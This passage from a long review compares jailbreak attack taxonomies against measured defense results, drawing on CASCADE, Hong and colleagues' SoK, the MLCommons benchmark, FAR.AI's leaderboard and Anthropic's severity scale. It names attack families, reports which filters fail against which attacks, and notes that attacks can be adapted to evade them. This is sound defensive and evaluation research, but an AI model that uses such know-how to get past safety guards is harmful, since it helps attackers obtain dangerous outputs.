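- Shuffle-based attacks make small surface edits, such as reordering tokens or adding spaces.
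- LLM-based attacks have another language model write or refine the prompts.
- Multi-round attacks steer the model gradually over a conversation.
- Flaw-based attacks exploit specific weaknesses, such as poor handling of some languages.
- Strategy-based attacks rely on manipulation that people designed, such as persuasion or a harmless-looking procedure.
- Template-based attacks start from a set of complete prompts and mutate them.

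Their benchmark covers 13 attacks and five defenses, so it can't include two attacks from each of the seven types. At least one type therefore has no second attack on which to test a prediction. Even in their longer list of 34 methods, the template-based type contains only GPTFuzzer. In their tests, Llama Guard's results on GPTFuzzer and PAIR were very different, which is compatible with the scheme because it puts the two in separate types. But one attack from each type can't show that attacks of the same type respond alike to a defense.

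Two of these types have at least two members among the attacks that Chu and colleagues tested. GCG, AutoDAN, COLD and the random search attack are logprob-based, and PAIR and TAP are LLM-based. For Prompt Guard, predictions from the type miss by 0.28 on average and predictions from the other five attacks miss by 0.49, a skill of 0.43. The logprob-based type would do much better without COLD, which uses gradients but lost only 13%. Six attacks are far too few to settle whether the scheme works, but they show that a scheme can be tested on measurements from other researchers. The labels of Zhou and colleagues could be tested the same way, since nobody has checked their pairing of weaknesses with defenses against measurements.

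Xu and colleagues also rate how many different prompts a method produces for one goal as low (fewer than 10), medium (10 to 100) or high (more than 100). This rating doesn't explain the Prompt Guard results. PAIR and TAP are rated high and lost little, which fits the idea that variety protects an attack. But the medium group includes AutoDAN, GPTFuzzer and the random search attack, which lost 98% to 100%, as well as COLD and DrAttack, which lost 10% to 13%. What the variants have in common, such as a well-known starting prompt, probably matters more than their number.

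### CASCADE: five representatives and many defenses

In *CASCADE Against Jailbreaks*, Luo and Han looked for good combinations of defenses. They started with 19 attacks in three categories: white-box attacks whose prompts transfer, black-box attacks that use templates, and black-box attacks that use a language model. They split the template category into attacks that dictate the style of the answer, assign a persona or disguise the request. Every attack in a subcategory had the same query budget, and a request counted as jailbroken if any attempt within the budget succeeded.

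After trying all 19 attacks on six undefended models, they kept only the strongest as representatives. They dropped personas, which did worse than plain requests on GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4. The five remaining attacks represent three categories. Adaptive (the random search attack) and DSN, which optimizes a suffix to suppress refusals, represent the transferable category. Refusal suppression and SequentialBreak, which hides the request among other tasks, represent the templates. ReNeLLM represents the attacks that use a language model.

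The table gives the average reduction on Vicuna and GPT-3.5, calculated from their full results. A negative value means the attack did slightly better with the defense in place.

| Defense | Adaptive | DSN | Refusal suppression | SequentialBreak | ReNeLLM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity filter | 0% | 98% | 0% | 0% | −2% |
| Prompt Guard 2 | 100% | 30% | 100% | 42% | −2% |
| WildGuard on the input | 100% | 97% | 98% | 76% | 29% |
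| Safety reminder | 2% | 67% | 19% | 3% | 0% |
| Llama Guard 3 on the output | 95% | 84% | 96% | 3% | 57% |

Adaptive and DSN belong to the same category, but two of the filters affect them very differently. The perplexity filter stops almost all of DSN's successes and none of Adaptive's, while Prompt Guard 2 stops all of Adaptive's and less than a third of DSN's. The templates differ just as much under Llama Guard 3, which stops 96% of refusal suppression's successes and 3% of SequentialBreak's.

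The held-out test can run on the four attacks that share a category with another attack. Skill is 0.31 for WildGuard, a guard model that flags harmful prompts. It is negative for the other four defenses, from −0.15 for the perplexity filter to −0.60 for Prompt Guard 2 and the safety reminder. Each class prediction comes from a single other attack, so these values are rough, but the underlying gaps are large.

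Selecting representative attacks makes the test harder to run. Keeping one attack from a subcategory is reasonable if all the attacks in it respond alike to a defense, but whether they do is what the test is meant to establish. Luo and Han also chose the representatives for their strength on undefended models, which they acknowledge may miss attacks aimed at a particular defense.

Query budgets also affect the reductions. ReNeLLM had 80 queries per request and refusal suppression had five. Luo and Han also report how often a single run through an attack's variants succeeds. By that measure, Llama Guard 3 removes about 75% of ReNeLLM's successes, against 57% when ReNeLLM can use its full budget. An attack with many tries needs only one answer to get past the guard, so part of its apparent resistance to a defense may come from the number of tries.

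Combining defenses worked better than any single one. Prompt Guard 2 and WildGuard together cut attack success by 87% on average across the five attacks, though ReNeLLM still succeeded on 43% of requests to Vicuna and 57% to GPT-3.5. For security-critical systems, Luo and Han recommend combining two input guards, the safety reminder and three output guards. This pipeline cut attack success by 97% but lowered the quality score for ordinary answers by about 9%.

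Three recommended combinations also cut attack success by 85% to 100% on two newer small models, GPT-5.4 mini and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite. With these combinations, the models refused 1% to 8% of harmless prompts chosen to look risky. The strongest current models could not be tested in the same way because the attacks almost never succeeded on them in trial runs, even without a defense, which left no meaningful reduction to measure.

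### Hong and colleagues: 20 attacks and nine defenses

Hong, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *SoK: Systematizing LLM Prompt Security*, ran the largest of these comparisons and have since revised it. They tested 20 attacks and nine defenses on six models available only through an interface and five open models. Some attacks and defenses need access to a model's internals, so only 1,662 combinations were workable, including runs without an attack or defense. They tested each combination on the same 100 harmful requests, half chosen because models often answer them outright and half because models more often refuse them.

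Their taxonomy allows several labels per attack, but for comparison they also put each attack into only one of five groups. For each attack, they report the share of its undefended success rate that remains when a defense is used, averaged over the defenses. The table shows the spread of this share on the open models within each of the four groups that contain more than one attack.

| Group | Attacks | Lowest share surviving | Highest share surviving |
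|---|---|---|---|
| Search or refinement by a language model | 5 | 53% (PastTense) | 73% (ReNeLLM) |
| Prompt transformation | 5 | 47% (CodeAttack) | 60% (ArtPrompt) |
| Decomposition or concealed intent | 5 | 44% (DeepInception) | 86% (DrAttack) |
| White-box optimization | 4 | 41% (IFSJ) | 95% (GCG) |

Predicting each of these 19 attacks from the rest of its group gives an average error of about 13 points, compared with 11 points when predicting from all the other attacks, so the skill is about −0.18. GCG contributes a lot to the negative score. It succeeded on only 8.2% of requests without a defense and 7.8% with one, so the 95% of its success rate that it retained mostly reflects how rarely it worked in the first place.

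An average over nine defenses could hide a group that predicts one defense well, but in two groups, attacks responded to the same defense in opposite ways. RPO, which adds an optimized safety instruction to the prompt, lowered GPTFuzzer's success rate by 36 percentage points but raised that of ReNeLLM, which belongs to the same group. It also lowered IFSJ's rate by 36 points and raised GCG's, although both are white-box optimization attacks. The increases for ReNeLLM, GCG and two other attacks ranged from 15 to 26 points.

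Hong and colleagues found a similar weakness when they compared the groups. On the closed models, prompt transformation led other attacks by 2.3 points, but without one method, CodeChameleon, it trailed by 1.7. On the open models, the language-model group led by 3.9 points, but without GPTFuzzer it trailed by 2.0. They concluded that the categories don't support a stable ranking.

One difference remained no matter which single method was removed. On the open models, transforming or breaking up a request often stopped a model from giving a harmful answer that it would have given to the plain request. This happened in more than 20% of cases for both groups, compared with less than 5% on the closed models. The researchers found cases where the smaller models had failed to understand the rewritten request. The groups therefore predicted whether a weak model could follow the prompt, which had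 nothing to do with defenses.

Some of the defenses block almost everything, so an attack's class has little to do with whether they stop it. One simple input filter wipes the whole prompt unless it contains a phrase that usually appears in refusals. On the closed models, it cut average attack success from 27% to 10%, but it also cut accuracy on harmless multiple-choice questions by 69 points. Defenses like this should be marked in any table used for the test.

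### Different judges and different versions of an attack

The three sets of results can't simply be combined to get more attacks per class, because the studies don't measure the same thing. PAIR succeeded on 64% of questions in Chu and colleagues' tests, but in Hong and colleagues' tests it succeeded on 10% for closed models and 27% for open models. GCG averaged 57% in the first study and 8% in the second, both times on five open models. The models, requests, settings and judges all differed.

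Even the helper model that writes an attack's prompts can affect how often the attack succeeds. Hong and colleagues ran ABJ, which disguises a request as an analysis task, on one target with four different helpers, and its success rate ranged from 27% to 61%. Studies that test ABJ with different helpers are therefore in effect testing different attacks.

The judge can change the apparent effect of a defense. RPO raised attack success by 3.2 points according to Hong and colleagues' main judge, a language model that is given only the answer. It lowered success by 0.8 points according to the HarmBench classifier, a difference too small to distinguish from zero, and by 2.0 points according to a list of refusal phrases. The HarmBench classifier's verdicts also depended on which text it was given as the request. It labeled 83% to 94% of the saved ABJ answers harmful when given the full jailbreak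 prompt, but only 3% to 18% of the same answers when given the original request.

A judge's accuracy may also differ between answers from defended and undefended models. Luo and Han checked the HarmBench classifier against their own labels and found 82% agreement on undefended answers and 90% on defended ones. If its errors on undefended answers are mostly false alarms, the measured attack success rate without the defense is too high, and the defense looks better than it is. Pooling results would require rescoring all the answers with a single judge.

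### Attackers who adapt

The test predicts how well a defense will work against attacks in their published form. Real attackers can change an attack that a defense blocks, so measurements on fixed attacks overstate the protection. The perplexity filter, for example, failed once researchers optimized suffixes to pass it.

A class can also stop predicting which defense works once attackers adapt. Prompt Guard blocked nearly all the otherwise successful attacks that start from an existing jailbreak prompt, but those starting prompts are easy to replace. AIM and the developer-mode prompts had circulated for more than a year when Meta released Prompt Guard in 2024, so its training data may well have included them. An attacker could run AutoDAN's genetic search from a new, unpublished prompt. The attack would stay in the same class, but the 100% reduction might not hold.

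Hong and colleagues' design partly accounts for this, because search-based attacks run their searches against the defended model and can use its replies. On the open models, GPTFuzzer kept an average of 56% of its undefended success rate across the defenses. But the searches used their standard settings, and nobody redesigned an attack for a particular defense.

A more demanding version of the held-out test would give attackers a fixed budget to adapt every attack to each defense before measuring the reductions. If a class still predicted which defense works under those conditions, it would help defenders prepare for new attacks of that kind, including attacks whose authors know which filter is in place. None of the studies here ran this test.

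## Using a classification in benchmarks, detectors and incident reports

Most people who use a classification do so to choose attacks for a benchmark, decide what a detector should flag, or describe an incident, and will never test whether it predicts which defenses work.

### A benchmark that samples by category

MLCommons published *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* in October 2026 as the first full test built on the classification by Maple and colleagues. It covers eight open-weight systems, of which five have more than about 31 billion parameters and three are smaller. MLCommons chose them by download counts, with at most one per vendor in each size class.

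The test starts from 264 plainly worded harmful requests, called seeds, with 24 for each of eleven hazards. To find them, MLCommons sent about 12,000 prompts to 12 systems and kept those that at least two systems answered unsafely. Within each hazard, it ranked these by how many systems had answered safely, and two reviewers picked the seeds from the top 75. Most systems therefore answer the seeds safely, so testers can see whether a jailbreak changes that.

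MLCommons tested each system on the original seeds and on jailbroken versions of them. It used twelve attacks, with at least one from each of the scheme's eight categories. It excluded the only attack in the category for disguised purposes from the analysis because its automated judge couldn't score the answers properly, which left eleven attacks in seven categories.

The headline measure is the resilience gap:

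resilience gap = safe-response rate on plain requests − safe-response rate under attack

The share of unsafe responses rose from 11.08% on plain requests to 18.65% under attack, an increase of 7.57 percentage points. The attack success rate alone would overstate the effect of the jailbreaks, because the 18.65% includes unsafe answers that the systems would have given anyway.

The gap between a system's unsafe-response rates with and without jailbreaks can mislead if the rates themselves aren't reported. Suppose one system answers 5% of plain requests and 25% of jailbroken ones unsafely, while another answers 30% of both unsafely. The second has a gap of zero but is less safe in both conditions. MLCommons therefore bases its grade for jailbreak resistance on the unsafe-response rate under attack, compared with a reference system.

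| Hazard | Gap (points) | Unsafe, plain requests | Unsafe, under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Violent crimes | 15.11 | 1.56% | 16.67% |
| Indiscriminate weapons | 14.20 | 3.65% | 17.85% |
| Non-violent crimes | 11.59 | 8.85% | 20.45% |
| Intellectual property | 8.60 | 14.06% | 22.66% |
| Hate | 4.08 | 17.71% | 21.79% |
| Sexual content | −2.64 | 20.31% | 17.67% |

The attacks made the rates of unsafe answers much more similar across hazards. MLCommons attributes this to there being more refusals to bypass for the hazards that systems refuse most reliably. The plain-request figures are rough, though, because each is based on 192 responses (24 seeds across eight systems). The 1.56% for violent crimes represents three unsafe answers.

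### Systems that did better under attack

The three smaller systems had an average gap of about 21 points, so the five larger ones must have averaged close to zero. Gemma 4 31B, DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Kimi K2.6 had negative gaps, meaning they gave fewer unsafe answers to jailbroken requests than to plain ones.

MLCommons offers several explanations and says they can't be distinguished using its results. A system may have failed to decode or follow the rewritten request and so given a harmless answer. The judge may have missed the harm in an obfuscated answer. Or the system may have refused because it recognized the jailbreak, regardless of the request it contained.

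These would mean very different things to a developer. Recognizing jailbreaks is a real defense, although it may also block harmless prompts that look like jailbreaks. Protection that comes from not understanding the request is likely to disappear as models improve, and an error by the judge provides no protection. A developer could tell them apart by putting harmless requests inside the same jailbreaks. A system that reacts to the jailbreak would refuse those too, while a system that can't decode the text would give a confused answer. MLCommons says it may test the two kinds of refusal separately in future.

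The judge's errors are large. On human-labelled responses, MLCommons found that it missed 16.4% of the unsafe answers and flagged 37.9% of the safe ones. These rates can't hold for the whole benchmark, because the judge would then flag at least 37.9% of any system's answers, and the measured rate under attack was 18.65%. The benchmark probably contains a much larger share of clear refusals, which are easy to judge, than the labelled sample did. Readers therefore can't use the published error rates to correct the results. MLCommons also warns that the errors may vary between attacks, so some of the difference between two categories could come from the judge.

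### What a category average can show

Role play and templates had the highest average rate of unsafe responses, 35.7%. Wrappers and schemas, which put the request into a structured format such as JSON, came next with 32.8%. Encoding tricks, direct orders to ignore the rules and both kinds of perturbation had rates between 12.0% and 14.9%, one to four percentage points above the rate for plain requests. MLCommons suggests that giving the model a legitimate-looking frame or a structure to fill works better than changing the surface form of a request.

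The MLCommons benchmark has eleven attacks in seven categories, fewer than two per category. When a category contains one attack, its average is that attack's result. Chu and colleagues' four obfuscation attacks succeeded between 16% and 63% of the time, so a benchmark that included only one of them could have placed obfuscation near the top or near the bottom. MLCommons acknowledges that the low rate for encoding may also be because some systems did not understand the encoded requests.

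The averages also depend on how MLCommons set up each attack. It tried several configurations on about 15 development prompts and three models, then kept the configurations that succeeded most often. One of those models, Qwen 2.5 7B, was later one of the systems tested and had also helped write the prompts for one attack. MLCommons says this may have inflated that system's gap but wouldn't have changed its grade.

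The benchmark can't establish that a category behaves as a unit, because it has too few attacks per category for the held-out test and includes no measurements with a defense in place. The classification is much more useful here for showing what the benchmark omits, which couldn't be counted without a scheme. The scheme has seventeen lowest-level classes and each attack belongs to one, so the benchmark's twelve attacks leave at least five classes untested.

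### A leaderboard built from techniques

FAR.AI, a nonprofit that researches the risks of advanced AI, assumes in its *AI Security Leaderboard* (July 2026) that attackers combine techniques, so it classifies each technique by its role in a combined attack. Of the 67 techniques listed, 23 are core strategies, which carry the harmful request. Another 21 are augmentations, such as a persona or a false claim of authority, and 17 are transformations, which encode the text or turn it into another medium. The last six are follow-ups, fixed messages that the attacker sends after the first reply.

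A program combined a core strategy with some augmentations, at most one transformation and sometimes a follow-up, which allows over 100 million combinations. FAR.AI tested 1,000 random combinations and 500 that an experienced red-teamer put together. It called a combination a universal jailbreak if it worked on at least 75% of the requests in any one of five domains: chemical, biological, radiological/nuclear, explosive and cyber. Each domain had 72 requests, and only combinations that passed two smaller screening rounds were tested on all of them.

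*Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) ranks the safeguards of four models by the estimated cost of finding one universal jailbreak through random search.

| Model | Universal jailbreaks among 1,000 random combinations | Among 500 expert combinations | Estimated cost to find one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | Over $14,000 |
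| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | Over $14,000 |

The cost for the last two models is a statistical lower bound. Finding nothing in 1,000 tries shows that such jailbreaks are rare in this set of combinations, but not that none exist. The figures also assume that the attacker already has FAR.AI's tools, so they are useful for comparing difficulty but are not market prices. They cover only fixed attacks. FAR.AI left out methods that search against the live model, such as GCG, because they are expensive, though it notes that they can be especially effective against well-defended models.

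FAR.AI's judge missed 23.6% of the successful jailbreaks in a labelled sample and wrongly marked 2.3% of the failed attempts as successful, so the counts for the two weaker models are more likely too low than too high.

FAR.AI randomizes the combinations, so each technique appears in some and not in others, independently of the rest. It can then measure a technique's effect by subtracting the success rate of the combinations without it from the rate of those with it, which isn't possible with a single label per attack. For visible techniques, this gives a way to estimate how much each contributed to a combined attack, which Zhou and colleagues lacked for the weaknesses in their scheme. Some techniques raised success on both vulnerable models in every domain, while others helped only in some cases.

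The dollar figure shows that Grok 4.5 was cheaper to break than Gemini 3.1 Pro in July 2026, but not which layer of protection failed, so a developer can't tell from it alone what to repair. FAR.AI recommends monitoring a model's reasoning and internal activations, filtering inputs and outputs separately, and testing combined attacks. It bases this advice on published defenses and its own red-teaming, but hasn't measured which defense stops which class of technique.

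### Guiding a detector with a scheme

In *Guarding the Guardrails*, Giarrusso and colleagues use their seven families to label a collection of attacks and to instruct a detector. They collected the attacks from 48 participants on a master's course at Sapienza University of Rome. Each participant had two hours to attack Minerva-7B, a small model trained on Italian and English. The nine tasks ranged from extracting harmful information to extracting a hidden word, and most conversations were in Italian.

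The researchers labelled all 1,364 conversations, 185 of which succeeded. A conversation could belong to several families, and most used more than one technique.

| Family | Conversations | Successes | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data poisoning (misleading the model through earlier turns or examples) | 198 | 34 | 17.2% |
| Impersonation and fictional scenarios | 696 | 105 | 15.1% |
| Persuasion | 250 | 36 | 14.4% |
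| Cognitive overload | 289 | 38 | 13.1% |
| Goal conflict | 624 | 74 | 11.9% |
| Privilege escalation | 100 | 11 | 11.0% |
| Encoding and obfuscation | 139 | 13 | 9.4% |
| *Automatic attacks (outside the families)* | 51 | 12 | 23.5% |
| *No technique* | 110 | 7 | 6.4% |

The order of the families means little. By a rough calculation, the gap between the first and the last is about two standard errors, and it is the largest of the 21 possible pairwise gaps. The tasks also differed in difficulty. Attempts to bypass arbitrary restrictions in the system prompt succeeded 48% of the time, so a family that participants happened to use on that task would look stronger.

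The ranking of attack families by success rate also depends on where each attack is counted. The scheme puts trigger strings found by automated search under encoding and obfuscation, but the results count them separately as automatic attacks. Counting those 51 conversations under encoding and obfuscation would raise that family's success rate from 9.4% to about 13% and move it from last place to the middle of the table.

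Techniques within the same family also differ widely in how often they succeed. Prefix injection succeeded in 31.1% of the combined attacks that used it, compared with 11.9% for the goal-conflict family it belongs to.

Giarrusso and colleagues tested detection on 91 successful conversations, leaving out the attacks on the system prompt and hidden word. They showed GPT-5 the user's messages and asked whether the user was attempting a jailbreak, once without the scheme and once with it.

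| | Detected with the scheme | Missed with the scheme |
|---|---|---|
| **Detected without the scheme** | 58 | 2 |
| **Missed without the scheme** | 13 | 18 |

Detection rose from 65.9% to 78.0%. The scheme changed the outcome in 15 conversations, 13 of them for the better. A split that uneven would occur by chance less than 1% of the time, so the improvement on these conversations is probably real.

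The result doesn't show that the scheme made GPT-5 better at telling attacks from ordinary conversations, because all 91 conversations were attacks and a detector that flagged everything would have scored 100%. Reading a long list of jailbreak techniques may have made the model more likely to flag any conversation, and ruling that out would require testing it on harmless ones. Giarrusso and colleagues argue that false alarms matter less than missed attacks, but the perplexity filter shows how quickly false alarms make a detector unusable when attacks are rare.

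The experiment also tested no other scheme, so any reasonable list of techniques might have helped as much. This scheme had an advantage on this test because the researchers refined it using attacks from the same challenge.

In a second task, GPT-5 had to name the techniques that had worked. Its recall, the share of the researchers' labels that it found, rose from 0.22 without the scheme to 0.26 with it for the seven families, and from 0.14 to 0.20 for the techniques one level down. Even with the definitions, GPT-5 missed about three-quarters of the family labels, so a system that chose a defense according to the family it named would often rely on an incomplete answer.

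### Scoring the severity of an incident

Deployed detectors don't have to sort attacks by technique. Anthropic describes safety classifiers for Claude Fable 5 that sort requests by hazard, based on what the user wants to do, from prohibited uses such as ransomware to benign ones such as fixing known flaws in code. When a jailbreak gets past the classifiers, the company has to decide how serious that is, and knowing the hazard and the technique isn't enough to do so.

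In July 2026, Anthropic published a draft scale for this purpose, called Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS). An incident involving Fable 5 had prompted it. According to Quartz (2026), Anthropic said the incident showed that the industry had no consistent way to evaluate jailbreaks, and it is developing the scale with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. The scale covers cybersecurity only and scores each jailbreak on four axes:

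- Capability gain is how far the jailbreak takes attackers beyond the tools they already have. Output that only an expert could sort into good and bad scores lower.
- Breadth is how many different targets or tasks the same technique works on. A technique that works on a single vulnerability scores zero.
- Ease of weaponization is how little effort and skill with language models an attacker needs to turn a known technique into a working attack.
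- Discoverability is how easily an attacker can obtain the technique. A public one gets the full score, and one that a trusted reporter keeps confidential gets zero.

The scores add up to a level from CJS-0 (informational) through low, medium and high to CJS-4 (critical), with each level meant to be several times as serious as the one before. If the capability gain is zero, scoring stops and the jailbreak is CJS-0. Otherwise the total sets the minimum level, which reviewers can raise, for example when no fix is likely soon or when the jailbreak has already produced a dangerous and hard-to-find vulnerability.

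Anthropic's main example is Log4Shell, a flaw made public in December 2021 in widely used logging software. The example compares a hypothetical jailbroken model that finds the flaw at that time, when no other tool could, with one that finds it today, when every scanner detects it. The model does the same thing in both cases, but the capability gain today is zero, so the level falls to CJS-0. An incident record therefore needs the date of the score, though the label for the prompt strategy wouldn't change.

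Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?* argues that a problem nobody can fully solve needs a standard measure of severity, so that organizations know what to deal with first. (CVSS is the standard scoring system for software vulnerabilities.) A severity level can do that, but it leaves out what a responder needs to know to fix the problem. These invented incidents show the difference:

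| Incident | Prompt strategy | What the attacker obtained | Urgency | Where to look for a fix |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | An unusual encoding | A working exploit that no available tool could produce | High | Decoding inputs before filtering them |
| B | The same encoding | A flaw that every scanner already finds | None (CJS-0) | As for A |
| C | A persona | The same exploit as in A | High | A filter trained on role-play prompts, or checks on the output |

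Incidents A and C are equally urgent but need different repairs. A CJS score could not separate them, because its four axes don't record how the prompt got past the safeguards. A survey's classes could separate them, but the label would help with repairs only if the class passes the held-out test. The classes could not separate A from B, since both need the same repair and differ only in urgency. An incident report therefore needs separate fields for the CJS score and the survey class, along with a note of which safeguards the prompt got past.

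### Publishing results without publishing attacks

Benchmarks and incident reports are most useful to other researchers when they include the prompts, but attackers can use those prompts too. Developers could also train their models against a published test set, and the models could then score well without becoming safer in general.

MLCommons publishes each system's grade and overall gap, but gives results by hazard and attack category only as averages across systems. This is partly because it decided to publish sensitive results for individual systems only with margins of error, and it can't calculate margins for v1.0 that account for the judge's mistakes. It shares the prompts, the code and the names of the attacks only with authorized reviewers. FAR.AI also releases a redacted report, and offers the full version on request to governments, AI safety institutes, developers and established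 security researchers.

Giarrusso and colleagues released their whole dataset with its labels, so anyone can relabel the conversations and check whether the families fit them. The release is probably less risky because their target was a small research model. Outsiders don't know which attack represents which category in the MLCommons benchmark, so they can't check an attack's placement or compare its results with other measurements of the same attack.

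Reporting a single jailbreak involves a similar choice. Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026), in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It*, say companies can usually fix a jailbreak once they know of it, but researchers lack a safe and reliable way to tell them. Anthropic has opened a program for researchers to submit possible cyber jailbreaks in Fable 5. Publishing a technique also raises its discoverability score on Anthropic's severity scale, which is a reason to report it privately first.

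A benchmark could publish the number of attacks in each category and the range of their success rates without naming the attacks. Readers could then see whether the 35.7% for role play and templates came from several attacks with similar results, one strong attack and one weak one, or a single attack.
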